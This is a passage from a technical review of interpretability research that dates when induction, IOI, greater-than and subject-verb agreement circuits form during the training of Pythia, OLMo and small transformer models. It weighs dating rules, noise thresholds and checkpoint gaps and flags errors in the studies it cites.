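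A simple way to date the middle of the rise is to find when the score reaches half of its final value. This works for models whose scores level off at different heights, but the date depends on what happens long after the circuit forms. If a head loses its function late in training, as some successor heads in Pythia do, its final score is low and the date moves earlier. Using half of the maximum score avoids this.

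With a fixed threshold, researchers can date a circuit while the model is still training. But a curve with a lower plateau or a gentler slope crosses the threshold later, even if it starts to rise at the same time. Aoyama and colleagues found that models trained with larger batches had lower final prefix-matching scores, so a fixed threshold could make induction heads in those models seem to form late.

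Dating a circuit by the point where its measure rises fastest requires neither a threshold nor a final value. But the date is sensitive to noise and to the choice of axis, since the steepest part of a curve plotted against tokens may not be the steepest when plotted against the logarithm of tokens. With few checkpoints, this method can only identify which interval between checkpoints has the largest slope.

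### Dating one head in Pythia 1B

The head L4.H4 (layer 4, head 4) is the strongest induction head in the finished Pythia 1B model. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* gives its scores at ten checkpoints, of which the last seven are:

| Tokens (billions) | Induction selectivity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.54 | 0.2 | 27.4 |
| 1.07 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| 6.29 | 171.8 | 48.1 |
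| 20.97 | 150.7 | 35.6 |
| 79.69 | 147.9 | 26.4 |
| 299.89 | 181.6 | 28.3 |

Almost the entire rise in selectivity happens between 1.07 and 6.29 billion tokens, with no measurement in between. A more precise date requires assuming a shape for the curve between these two points. The next table shows the results of joining them with a straight line, against either tokens or the logarithm of tokens.

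| Rule | Date, token axis (billions) | Date, logarithmic axis (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| First knot, extending the rise back to 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Threshold of 50 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Fastest rise, middle of the steepest interval | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Half of the final value, 90.8 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| First measured checkpoint above 50 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The dates for this one head differ by a factor of six. The first knot looks precise only because the fit assumes a straight line. If selectivity stayed low until 5 billion tokens and then rose sharply, the knot would be at 5 billion and the three-line fit would be almost as good. The measurements show only that the head passed 50 between 1.07 and 6.29 billion tokens.

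Measuring more of Pythia's saved checkpoints could narrow this range, because steps 1,000 and 2,000 both fall inside it. In a separate noise test in the same paper, the highest induction selectivity of any head in the model had already reached 125 at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. If that head was L4.H4, its selectivity had passed both 50 and half of its final value by then, and most of the interpolated dates in the table are too late. If it was another head, L4.H4 may have formed later, but the model still had its first strong induction head by 2.1 billion tokens, a third of the 6.3 billion that the ten checkpoints suggest.

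The participation ratio gives an earlier date. It jumps from 2.6 to 27.4 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, falls to 13.2, and then rises again, so it passes half of its final value twice, once before 0.54 billion tokens and once after 1.07 billion. At the first jump, the head's induction selectivity is 0.2, which means it attends to the right token less than it would if it spread its attention evenly. Its output has begun to vary with the text, but it is not yet an induction head.

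*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* reports a roughly twelvefold lead, at 0.54 billion tokens versus 6.3 billion. Given the gaps between measurements, the true lead could be anywhere from twofold to 47-fold.

### Noise and thresholds

Random attention sometimes lands on the right token, so a head that has learned nothing can get a high prefix-matching score when the context is only four tokens long. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that a score had to reach 0.72 at a context length of 4, 0.35 at 8 and 0.16 at 16 to be significant at the 1% level. Their models with these context lengths did not form induction heads by this standard, even though some of their raw scores were high.

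For selectivity, Xu measures the noise in the trained model itself by replacing the correct position with a random one, 500 times per model. In Pythia 1B, the 99th percentile of these null scores stayed between 1.45 and 2.08 at five checkpoints from step 1,000 to the end of training, so a cutoff of 2 is a reasonable noise floor for the whole period. The maximum null score is unsuitable because it ranged from 7 to 768, as a few heads happened to focus on a randomly chosen position.

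If the same noise floor holds slightly earlier in training, L4.H4 first rose above it between 0.54 and 1.07 billion tokens. But a score above the noise is only weak evidence that a head matters to the circuit. At the end of training, 33 of the 128 heads in Pythia 1B exceeded the 99th percentile, and only three met Xu's threshold of 50.

The number of heads also matters when comparing model sizes. If each head has a 1% chance of passing the threshold by luck, there would be about 14 false positives on average among the 1,440 heads of the largest Pythia model and fewer than one among the 48 heads of the 70-million-parameter model. With a low threshold, the larger model could seem to form its first induction head earlier just because it has more heads.

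Xu chose the threshold of 50 by removing heads from the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Without the heads above 50, the model's accuracy on the induction test fell to zero. In Pythia 1B, removing the heads above 50 had 94% of the effect of removing the complete set, which was the six heads above 30. However, the intact model got only 81 of the 2,000 test sequences right (4.05%), so the missing 6% is about five sequences, too few to decide between the two thresholds. In the example above, lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 moves the date of L4.H4 from 2.5 to 1.9 billion tokens.

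Very early checkpoints also need more numerical precision. In Pythia 1B, some attention values were too small for the 16-bit numbers that researchers normally use to save memory, which made the selectivity ratios undefined. Xu used 32-bit numbers instead.

Differences between training runs also add uncertainty, though apparently less than the gaps between checkpoints do. Aoyama and colleagues ran each of six training set-ups with three random seeds, and the standard deviation of the first knot ranged from about 2% to 16% of its date. The true variation could be larger, since all runs used the same checkpoints. With their largest batch, the knot came at around 430 million tokens, where the checkpoints are 100 million tokens apart.

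## Dating the induction circuit

Published estimates of when the induction circuit forms range from about 20 million to 23 billion tokens into training. Part of this spread is real, because models trained on fewer tokens per step form the circuit after less text. The rest comes from different measures, different rules for choosing a date, and gaps between checkpoints.

### The phase change of 2022

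Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, with one run per model. They trained 28 of these, with one to six layers each, for the study. The other six, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, were ordinary language models that Anthropic also used for other projects.

Their main measure compares how well a model predicts early and late tokens in the same text:

in-context learning score = (loss at token 50) − (loss at token 500)

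The loss is in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms, so a score of 0.4 means the correct token gets about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

The score stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then barely changed. Before the rise, predictions largely stopped improving after the first 50 tokens of a text, whereas afterwards they kept improving as the text went on. Using positions other than 50 and 500 did not change this result.

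The final score was about the same in a two-layer model and the model with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of this advantage within the first ten tokens, so the advantage cancels out in the difference. The score is therefore useful for dating the change but not for comparing how well large and small models use context.

Three other things happened in the same window:

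- Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared.
- The loss curve showed a bump, a short stretch in which the loss fell faster than just before or after.
- The pattern of losses on individual tokens, which had been changing in one direction, turned sharply in another.

Standard one-layer models showed none of these changes.

Olsson and colleagues also compared the models' predictions before and after the change on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The models got much better at finishing the name "Dursleys" once it had appeared in the text. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and an induction head would predict it again.

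### How firmly the original evidence fixes the date

Olsson and colleagues marked the window where the in-context learning score changed fastest, so they dated a change in behaviour rather than the formation of the circuit. They had good evidence linking this change to induction heads in small models. In small models without MLPs, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. They did not run this test on the six larger models, where the evidence is only correlational. As they point out, the formation of induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning could have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine heads from different layers.

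The window is also less precise than it looks. The researchers saved checkpoints of the small models every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens. In their details on these models, they date the change to roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens, which overlaps with the better-known range only between 2.5 and 3 billion. In later papers, Tigges and colleagues cite 2 to 5 billion, while Aoyama and colleagues cite 1 to 3 billion.

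The six larger models have checkpoints only at each doubling of the step count. These fall at 1.07, 2.15 and 4.29 billion tokens, except that the third comes later in the two largest models because the number of tokens per step increased. The agreement across these sizes therefore holds only to within about a factor of two.

The researchers checked whether a change in the training settings could have caused the phase change. They concluded that the phase change did not coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate or in weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. This is clear for weight decay, which they reduced only at about 5 billion tokens in the small models. But the learning-rate warm-up in those models ended at 1.5 billion tokens, and the phase change happened between 1 and 3 billion.

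Later experiments suggest that the end of warm-up does not trigger the formation of induction heads. In Aoyama and colleagues' two-layer models, warm-up took about 10 million tokens, but induction heads began to form after 21 million to 430 million tokens, depending on the batch size and context length.

To test the effect of the training text, Olsson and colleagues trained a second set of small models only on books, and the phase change developed in the same way. Their other models all read the same tokens in the same order, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Some of the agreement between sizes could therefore come from a particular stretch of text that those models all reached at the same time. The book-trained models are evidence against this explanation, but they have at most six layers.

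### Dates in Pythia

The Pythia models allow a test on different text, although they were also all trained on data in the same order. Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion training tokens in most of the sizes they examined, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) dated induction heads by the first checkpoint at which the best prefix-matching score passed a threshold. They needed the date because they suspected that the phase change was a turning point in how well a model's predictions fit human reading times. Early in training, the predictions become a better guide to how long people take to read each word, but after a certain point the fit gets worse.

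In the Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters, the score was first above the threshold at step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. The previous checkpoint is step 512, so the score crossed the threshold between 1.07 and 2.10 billion tokens. The in-context learning score rose fastest over about the same period, between 1 and 2 billion tokens. Both results are earlier than the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

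Pythia 1B fits this pattern. At step 1,000, its strongest induction head had a selectivity of 125, which is 69% of the highest value at the end of training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* reports that the number of heads above the noise level then grew from 20 to 33 by step 5,000, the same number as at the end of training. A measure that adds up many heads, like that of Tigges and colleagues, can therefore give a later date than one that follows only the strongest head.

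Pythia's first strong induction heads form before the learning rate peaks. Warm-up lasts until step 1,430, so at step 1,000 the learning rate has reached only about 70% of its peak, assuming it climbs linearly.

### Much earlier dates in models with small batches

Aoyama and Wilcox also trained their own GPT-2-style models. In a two-layer model trained with batches of four sequences, induction heads appeared at the 64-million-token checkpoint. The previous checkpoint was at 32 million tokens, and between the two, the model's in-context learning score began to diverge from that of a one-layer model.

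This is about 33 times earlier than in Pythia when measured in tokens, but much later when measured in steps. Each batch had four sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 4,096 tokens in total, so the model had trained for about 15,600 steps by then, compared with 1,000 in Pythia. The small model in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) formed its induction circuit at a similar point, between steps 9,000 and 17,500. It had two previous-token heads in the first layer and two induction heads in the second.

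A caption in Aoyama and Wilcox's paper gives Pythia's batch size as 2,048, but 2,048 is the model's context length.

Aoyama and Wilcox also trained versions of the two-layer model with a penalty for attending to the token an induction head would copy. The best prefix-matching score then stayed close to zero throughout training, and the in-context learning score ended lower than in the normal model. This is further evidence that a rise in the in-context learning score is a sign that induction heads have formed, at least in small models.

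### Three models of about one billion parameters

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, a preprint by a single author, extends the comparison beyond Pythia. It covers three models:

| Model | Design | Training text, as listed in the preprint | Tokens per step | First checkpoint available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Standard transformer | The Pile | 2.1 million | Before training |
| OLMo 1B | Standard transformer | DCLM, a filtered web collection | 2.1 million | 2.1 billion tokens |
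| OLMoE | Uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token | DCLM | 4.2 million | 21.0 billion tokens |

The study was meant to examine ten checkpoints per model, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. At each checkpoint, it scored every head on 2,000 sequences of random tokens. Each sequence contains a token pair A B once and ends with a second A. The main rule dates the circuit to the first checkpoint where at least three heads have a selectivity of 50 or more.

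This test repeats only a single pair of tokens, whereas Olsson and colleagues repeated a whole block of random tokens. They observed that many induction heads match several preceding tokens rather than one. Such heads may score lower on this test, which could make the circuit seem to form later.

The preprint's list of checkpoints contains errors. It gives 8.4 million tokens for step 8 of Pythia 1B and 67 million for step 64, but at 2,097,152 tokens per step, the correct figures are 16.8 and 134 million. It also lists only 26 checkpoints instead of 30. The wrong token counts do not affect the main dates, because they concern checkpoints from long before any strong induction head formed. Recalculated from the step numbers, those dates are:

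- **Pythia 1B:** 6.3 billion tokens (step 3,000)
- **OLMo 1B:** 23.1 billion tokens (step 11,000)
- **OLMoE:** 21.0 billion tokens (step 5,000)

The date for OLMoE is only an upper limit, because at least five heads already pass the threshold at its first checkpoint.

### Whether OLMo 1B is really later

At face value, OLMo 1B needed nearly four times as much text as Pythia 1B. Much of that gap depends on requiring three heads.

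In the finished OLMo 1B, exactly three heads have a selectivity of at least 50. Two of them had passed this threshold by step 5,000, or 10.5 billion tokens. The third, apparently a head in layer 12 that ends at 56, passed it only at the last checkpoint, after about 3 trillion tokens. If these results are right, the third head counted at 23.1 billion tokens must have been a different head that later fell below 50. The main date for OLMo would then depend on a head that is not part of the final circuit.

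Two heads also seem to be enough for the task. Xu removed heads from the finished OLMo 1B, and removing the two with a selectivity of at least 100 had nearly the full effect on induction accuracy. However, the intact model got only 1% of the test sequences right, so this result is based on about 20 sequences.

It is less clear when the first head formed. In a table in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, one of the final heads passes the threshold at OLMo's first checkpoint, at 2.1 billion tokens, but in the text, induction appears at about 10 billion. Another result in the preprint supports the earlier date. The first heads to pass the threshold all stay in the final set of three and make up a third of it, so there must have been just one. The table lists one head at 2.1 billion tokens and two at 10.5 billion.

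Caution is still warranted because the same table lists one of Pythia 1B's final induction heads as passing the threshold at 0.5 billion tokens. This contradicts the rest of the preprint, where no Pythia head passes before 6.3 billion tokens on the main set of checkpoints.

The next table shows how the date depends on the number of heads required. Each range, in billions of tokens, runs from the last checkpoint with too few heads to the first with enough. The table leaves out the doubtful Pythia entry and includes the separate measurement at step 1,000.

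| Heads with selectivity of at least 50 | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.07–2.10 | By 2.10, or 2.10–10.5 if the text is right | By 21.0 |
| Two | 1.07–6.29 | 2.10–10.5 | By 21.0 |
| Three | 1.07–6.29 | 10.5–23.1 | By 21.0 |
| Five | 1.07–6.29 | Never | By 21.0 |

If the circuit counts as formed once a model has two strong heads, the ranges for Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B overlap, so it could have formed at the same time in both. If three are required, OLMo is later by a factor of at least 1.7, since Pythia had five strong heads by 6.3 billion tokens and OLMo had only two at 10.5 billion. This difference holds at the chosen threshold, but it reflects how many heads attend strongly to the right token rather than when the model first has a working circuit.

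Requiring a fixed number of strong heads is also a much stricter test for OLMo than for Pythia 1B. According to Xu, only 4.7% of OLMo's 256 heads (about 12) are above the noise level for induction by the end of training, compared with 25.8% of Pythia 1B's 128 (about 33).

The number of strong heads can vary widely for other reasons too. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that 12 of the 128 heads in a normally trained model reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, but many heads peaked early and then declined.

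Researchers cannot attribute even the delay in the third head to the training text, because Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B also differ in design and number of heads per layer, and there is only one run of each. To establish when OLMo's first two heads formed, researchers would need to measure more checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 5,000, if available, and others from before step 1,000.

### The dates side by side

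The table below gives dates in tokens, with a range where the checkpoints on either side are known. For Aoyama and colleagues, it shows the earliest and latest dates among the six set-ups they ran with three random seeds, converted from steps to tokens.

| Study | Model | Tokens per step | Measure | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Small models, two to six layers | About 1 million | Several signs of the phase change | Approximate range | 1–3 billion |
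| Olsson and colleagues | Models with more than one layer, up to 13 billion parameters | About 1 million, later more in the two largest | In-context learning score | Fastest change | 2.5–5 billion |
| Tigges and colleagues | Most Pythia sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion | 2.1 million | Total score of induction heads in the circuit | Visible rise | Soon after 2 billion |
| Aoyama and Wilcox | Pythia 70 million, 160 million and 410 million | 2.1 million | Best prefix-matching score | First checkpoint above a threshold | 1.07–2.10 billion |
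| Aoyama and Wilcox | GPT-2 style, two layers | 4,096 | Best prefix-matching score | First checkpoint above a threshold | 32–64 million |
| Aoyama and colleagues | GPT-2 style, two layers | 1,024 | Best prefix-matching score | First knot | 21 million |
| Aoyama and colleagues | GPT-2 style, two layers | 524,288 | Best prefix-matching score | First knot | 430 million |
| *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* | Pythia 1B | 2.1 million | Induction selectivity | One head at 50 or more | 1.07–2.10 billion |
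| *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* | Pythia 1B | 2.1 million | Induction selectivity | Three heads at 50 or more | 1.07–6.29 billion |
| *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* | OLMo 1B | 2.1 million | Induction selectivity | Two heads at 50 or more | 2.10–10.5 billion |
| *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* | OLMo 1B | 2.1 million | Induction selectivity | Three heads at 50 or more | 10.5–23.1 billion |
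| *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* | OLMoE | 4.2 million | Induction selectivity | Three heads at 50 or more | By 21.0 billion |

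## Dating the IOI, greater-than and agreement circuits

In the Pythia models, greater-than performance rises almost immediately after the first induction heads form, and IOI follows a few billion tokens later. Subject-verb agreement begins to improve before either. These dates come mainly from a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues. Later work supports its rough timing for IOI but shows a more complicated order of events.

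### What the 2024 study measured

Tigges and colleagues tested behaviour in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion. They used 70 prompts each for IOI and gendered pronouns, and 200 each for greater-than and agreement. Using more IOI prompts made little difference to the results.

| Task | When behaviour improves | Heads the study dates | Differences between sizes |
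|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Immediately after induction heads emerge | Induction heads, soon after 2 billion tokens in most models; successor heads, at about the same time | Sizes above 160 million learn at about the same rate |
| IOI | With the name-mover heads or just after | Name-mover heads, at 2–8 billion tokens; copy suppression heads, over a similar period | 70 million never learns the task; 410 million to 2.8 billion learn it fastest |
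| Gendered pronoun | No token count stated | None | Sizes above 70 million learn at about the same rate |
| Subject-verb agreement | No token count stated | None | 70 million gets worse near the end |

On each task, all models except the smallest performed about equally well by the end of training. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters did not make a model learn faster. The researchers found a similar ceiling in existing Pythia scores on four harder multiple-choice tests: SciQ and ARC Easy (school science), PIQA (everyday physics) and WinoGrande (common-sense puzzles). They did not look for circuits behind those scores.

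Their conclusion that components emerge at "similar token counts" allows for large differences. The range for name-mover heads is 2 to 8 billion tokens, a factor of four, and it contains only three of Pythia's saved checkpoints, at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000.

### Greater-than

To continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a model has to find the start year and then give later years higher probability. An induction head can help find the start year, because at the second "17" it attends to the digits that followed the first. But if the head just copies those digits, the model outputs 32, which is wrong.

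In GPT-2 small, MLPs compare the years in the greater-than task. Tigges and colleagues dated the behaviour and the attention heads that can find the start year, but not these MLPs, because researchers know too little about what the MLPs do in general to score them.

An experiment by Dahiya suggests that this comparison was still missing or weak at 2.1 billion tokens (step 1,000). Dahiya replaced the model's internal state at the last two digits of the start year with the state from a prompt with a different year, which should lower the score if the model uses the start year correctly. At the end of training, the replacement lowered the score by 0.67 to 0.74 in the models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. At step 1,000, it raised the score by 0.08, 0.10 and 0.32 respectively.

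At that checkpoint, information about the start year was pushing all three models towards wrong answers. Copying by induction heads would have this effect, but the experiment does not identify which heads were responsible. The 410-million-parameter model was already slightly better than chance, at 55% accuracy, so an early rise in performance does not prove that the final mechanism is in place.

Successor heads are a poor guide to how this circuit develops late in training, because their total score falls while performance on the task holds up. In the 160-million-parameter model, the main successor head, 5.9 (layer 5, head 9), loses this function near the end of training, just as head 11.0 gains it.

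### Indirect object identification

For IOI, the name-mover heads emerged as performance on the task improved, or just before. Copy suppression heads emerged at different speeds and with different strengths. The 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models had learning curves closer to that of the 160-million-parameter model than to those of the mid-sized models, which learned faster.

Dahiya later measured how often Pythia models prefer the right name to the repeated one during the early period when they do worse than chance. The table shows the low point for five sizes:

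| Parameters | Step | Tokens (billions) | Prompts where the right name wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2,000 | 4.19 | 32% |
| 410 million | 2,000 | 4.19 | 29% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 2.10 | 36% |
| 6.9 billion | 2,000 | 4.19 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 2,000 | 4.19 | 42% |

At 4.2 billion tokens, the 410-million-parameter model was doing no better than the 160-million or 6.9-billion model, although it is among the fastest to learn IOI, so its lead must have developed later. The lowest accuracy a model reaches is weak evidence about the effect of size, because it varies so much between runs. In nine further runs of the 160-million model, it ranged from 15 to 36%, a wider spread than across the five sizes in the table.

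The 70-million-parameter model also favours the repeated name early in training but never learns IOI, so this preference does not reliably predict that a model will later learn the task.

The date of the recovery depends on the test prompts. At step 3,000, the 160-million-parameter model was starting to recover on ordinary prompts. On prompts whose names take up two tokens each, it ranked the right name above the wrong one only 27% of the time, up from 7.5% at step 2,000. That figure reached 93% by the end of training.

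These tests compare only two names. At its low point, the 160-million-parameter model gave the repeated name a probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%. On almost 99% of prompts, its top prediction was neither name.

Models other than Pythia also prefer the repeated name early in training. OLMo 1B chose the right name on only 44% of prompts at an early checkpoint. Dahiya found that in two GPT-2 models from Stanford, the response to the repetition already hurt performance at step 1,500, when the head that later suppresses the repeated name still had almost no effect.

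### The order of events in Pythia 160M

The 160-million model is the best place to reconstruct how the IOI circuit develops, because two studies identified individual heads in it. In the workshop version of their paper, Tigges and colleagues list these heads in the circuit at the end of training:

| Role | Heads |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.6 |
| Induction | 4.6, 4.11, 5.0 |
| S-inhibition | 6.6, 7.2, 7.9 |
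| Name-mover | 8.2, 8.10, 9.4, 10.7 |
| Copy suppression that helps the task | 8.9 |

Two other heads, 9.1 and 9.5, work against the right answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the same four name-mover heads in its summary of the circuit.

Dahiya also found head 8.9, but with a different method: replacing each head's output in the finished model with an average and selecting the head whose replacement hurt IOI performance the most. Two methods identified the same head out of 144, which is good evidence that 8.9 matters to the finished circuit.

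Together with the earlier results on induction, this gives the following sequence:

| Tokens (billions) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.07–2.10 | The best induction head passes its threshold |
| 4.19 | The model prefers the repeated name on 68% of prompts; head 8.9 gives that name's second mention 0.9% of its attention |
| 6.29 | Head 8.9 gives the second mention 85% of its attention; behaviour is starting to recover |
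| 299.89 | Head 8.9 gives the second mention 93% of its attention; the average logit difference is 3.8 in favour of the right name |

In the 160-million-parameter model, induction heads have to form before the IOI circuit can work, because the circuit has no duplicate-token heads and depends on induction heads to detect the repeated name. The larger models have duplicate-token heads, so the same order need not hold for them.

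The next heads to matter copy names without choosing the right one. Dahiya found 21 heads that pushed the model towards the wrong answer at 4.2 billion tokens. Replacing their outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name improved the logit difference by 0.80. In a second test, changing the name these heads read at its first mention changed their output to match, which shows that they were copying it.

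Some of these 21 heads are also on the list from Tigges and colleagues, which shows that they later help to produce the right answer. They include two of the four final name-mover heads (8.2 and 10.7), two induction heads (4.6 and 4.11) and one S-inhibition head (6.6). As training continued, the group as a whole stopped hurting performance and eventually improved it. A date based on the name-mover score can be too early for IOI, because these heads could apparently copy names while the model was still getting the task wrong.

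Suppression of the repeated name develops later, but its date depends on the measure. Head 8.9's attention to the second mention reached 91% of its final value between 4.2 and 6.3 billion tokens, so by that measure the head formed in this interval. Over the same interval, its direct effect on the repeated name's logit went from −0.03 to −1.34, or 22% of the final −6.22. If the head counts as formed when it reaches half its final effect, it formed after 6.3 billion tokens.

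A separately trained 160-million-parameter model, with checkpoints every 50 steps around the low point in accuracy, shows the same order more clearly. The copying heads were already harmful at step 1,800, accuracy was lowest at step 2,850, and the suppressing heads reliably helped only from step 6,000. Tigges and colleagues could not have seen this order from the dates they report, because those dates place the name-mover and copy suppression heads in the same broad period.

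Nobody has directly dated the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name-mover heads away from the repeated name. The best clue comes from disrupting the model's internal state at the second "John", where the signal about the repetition originates. This raised the logit difference by about 0.9 at 4.2 billion tokens but lowered it by 4.1 at the end of training. The S-inhibition heads were therefore probably not yet using the signal effectively at 4.2 billion tokens. The same reversal occurs in the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters.

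When all the parts first worked together is also unclear. Tigges and colleagues ran their path-patching tests only on checkpoints after the circuit had formed, and the plots in the workshop version begin near 30 billion tokens. If that was the first checkpoint with every type of component, the complete circuit took several times as many tokens to appear as the first name-mover heads did. But the researchers may have started there for another reason, in which case the tests don't cover the period from 8 to 30 billion tokens.

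From that point on, the circuit was stable. The identified name-mover and copy suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the answer. The heads identified for each earlier step of the circuit generally accounted for more than half of that step's effect. These shares did not change dramatically in any of the four model sizes tested.

Head 4.6 in this model may never have been a name-mover in the IOI circuit, although the study reports that it acquired that function after 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost it at 30 billion. The study's diagram of the final circuit lists 4.6 as an induction head. Induction heads also copy tokens, so 4.6 could have passed the copying test without being a name-mover.

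### Whether these heads cause the improvement

Tigges and colleagues are "reasonably sure" that the heads whose emergence they dated are responsible for the improvement in behaviour, because these heads emerge with the behaviour or just before it and contribute most of the formed circuit's performance.

The first reason is weaker than it looks from the curves. In the final version of the paper, part of the match between heads and behaviour comes from counting only heads already in the circuit. Normalising the totals also hides how large they are. If one model's total rises from 0 to 3 and another's from 0 to 0.3, their normalised curves can look identical, even though the second model's heads may be too weak to matter.

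The workshop version avoids the problem with normalisation by plotting the raw score of one head per model, the earliest of its type in the circuit. It gives the same dates, so the dates don't seem to depend on adding up the heads. But it still selects heads from the circuit, and its raw scores are hard to compare. The axis for copy suppression reaches about 0.4 in the plot of all sizes but only 0.006 in the plot for the 160-million-parameter model. The study's threshold for a copy suppression head is 10%, so the second plot may use a different scale.

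Events can also coincide because they share a cause. Tigges and colleagues mention the quantization model of neural scaling, a theory in which models learn skills in order of how often the training text requires them. All Pythia models were trained on the same text, so the theory would explain why a skill appears at a similar time in each. It also implies that two skills required equally often would appear together even if neither depended on the other.

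Stronger evidence comes from the experiment in which Dahiya transplanted the mature suppression head into early checkpoints. It also changed how often the right name won:

| Parameters | Right name wins at the low point | After the transplant | In the finished model without the head's normal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 32% | 69% | 78% |
| 410 million | 29% | 89% | 90% |
| 1 billion | 36% | 81% | 99% |

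A mature suppression head is therefore enough to correct many of the early mistakes. The finished models mostly avoid these mistakes even without it, so other components must also contribute to the recovery. The transplant may overstate what the head did at the time, because the head transplanted into the 160-million-parameter model was at its final strength, while the model's own head at 6.3 billion tokens had less than a quarter of that effect.

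No comparable experiment exists for the name-mover heads in IOI or the successor heads in greater-than. The evidence for these heads still comes from their timing and their role in the circuit after it has formed.

### Gendered pronouns

Tigges and colleagues found that all models with more than 70 million parameters learned the pronoun task at roughly the same rate. The 2.8-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at the task soon after learning it.

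The study does not follow any single part of the pronoun circuit through training. What it does measure is how much the set of components changes, using the Jaccard similarity:

similarity = (components in both circuits) ÷ (components in either circuit)

The result is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. In all four tasks, the circuits gradually became more similar to the final one, with many fluctuations. The pronoun circuit changed significantly late in training, long after the models had learned the task. Dating it by its resemblance to the final circuit would therefore give a much later date than dating it by the models' behaviour.

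Circuits in larger models tended to be more stable and have more components. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for IOI and agreement, and 0.9 for greater-than. Larger models would therefore more easily meet a rule that requires a fixed number of components.

### When models learn subject-verb agreement

Tigges and colleagues dated when agreement behaviour appeared, but not when any component of the circuits formed. They found circuits at individual checkpoints and confirmed that MLPs dominate them. Their plot of the behaviour begins at about 1 billion tokens, so it leaves out anything the models learned earlier.

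In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) looked at earlier checkpoints. They used BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ in a single point of grammar, and MultiBLiMP, a multilingual version. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the correct form a higher probability, so chance is 50%.

| Model | Test | Main improvement | Accuracy levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
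| Pythia 1B | BLiMP | Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens | About 4 billion |
| OLMo 1B | BLiMP | By 2 billion, with a further change at 4 billion | About 33 billion |
| BLOOM 1B | MultiBLiMP | At 6 billion | About 55 billion |

In Pythia 1B, accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from about 50% to above 90%. A smaller change in the curve at 1 billion tokens suggests that the model learned some kinds of agreement first, such as irregular plurals like "women". By 4 billion tokens, it had learned harder cases, where a distracting clause separates the subject from the verb.

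The easier agreement cases seem to come before the induction circuit. At 1.07 billion tokens, the head that later became Pythia 1B's strongest induction head was still far below the threshold for a strong one. This order is consistent with how the circuits work, since agreement relies mainly on MLPs and, unlike induction, does not require the model to find an earlier copy of the current token.

The date for OLMo is an upper limit, because its first available checkpoint is at 2 billion tokens. OLMo's accuracy levelled off after about eight times as many tokens as Pythia's, even though the models are about the same size and were given the same test. As with the induction circuit, too much else differs between the two models to tell what caused the delay. The BLOOM result is harder to compare because its test covers several languages and the size of the improvement varied by language.

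These accuracies are also not directly comparable with the scores in the 2024 study. Many words could follow "The keys on the cabinet", so a model can give both "are" and "is" a low probability. If it still prefers "are", it gets the pair right but has a small probability difference. In the workshop version, the agreement axis goes up to only about 0.2, compared with 1 for greater-than.

### What changes after accuracy levels off

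Accuracy does not show whether a model keeps using the same mechanism. To examine this, Bayazit and colleagues trained sparse crosscoders, small networks that describe the activations of several checkpoints with one shared set of features. Each feature responds to a pattern in the text, such as a word ending or a grammatical category, and only a few are active at a time. The crosscoders had 16,384 features and described the output of the middle layer.

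The researchers then estimated how much each feature contributes to agreement at each checkpoint. Its indirect effect, IE, is the change in the following quantity when the feature is set to zero:

log p(wrong verb form) − log p(right verb form)

A positive effect means that the feature was helping. To compare three checkpoints, they divided the size of the effect at one checkpoint by the total:

relative effect at checkpoint c = |IE_c| ÷ (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

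These are some of the features they found in Pythia 1B:

| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

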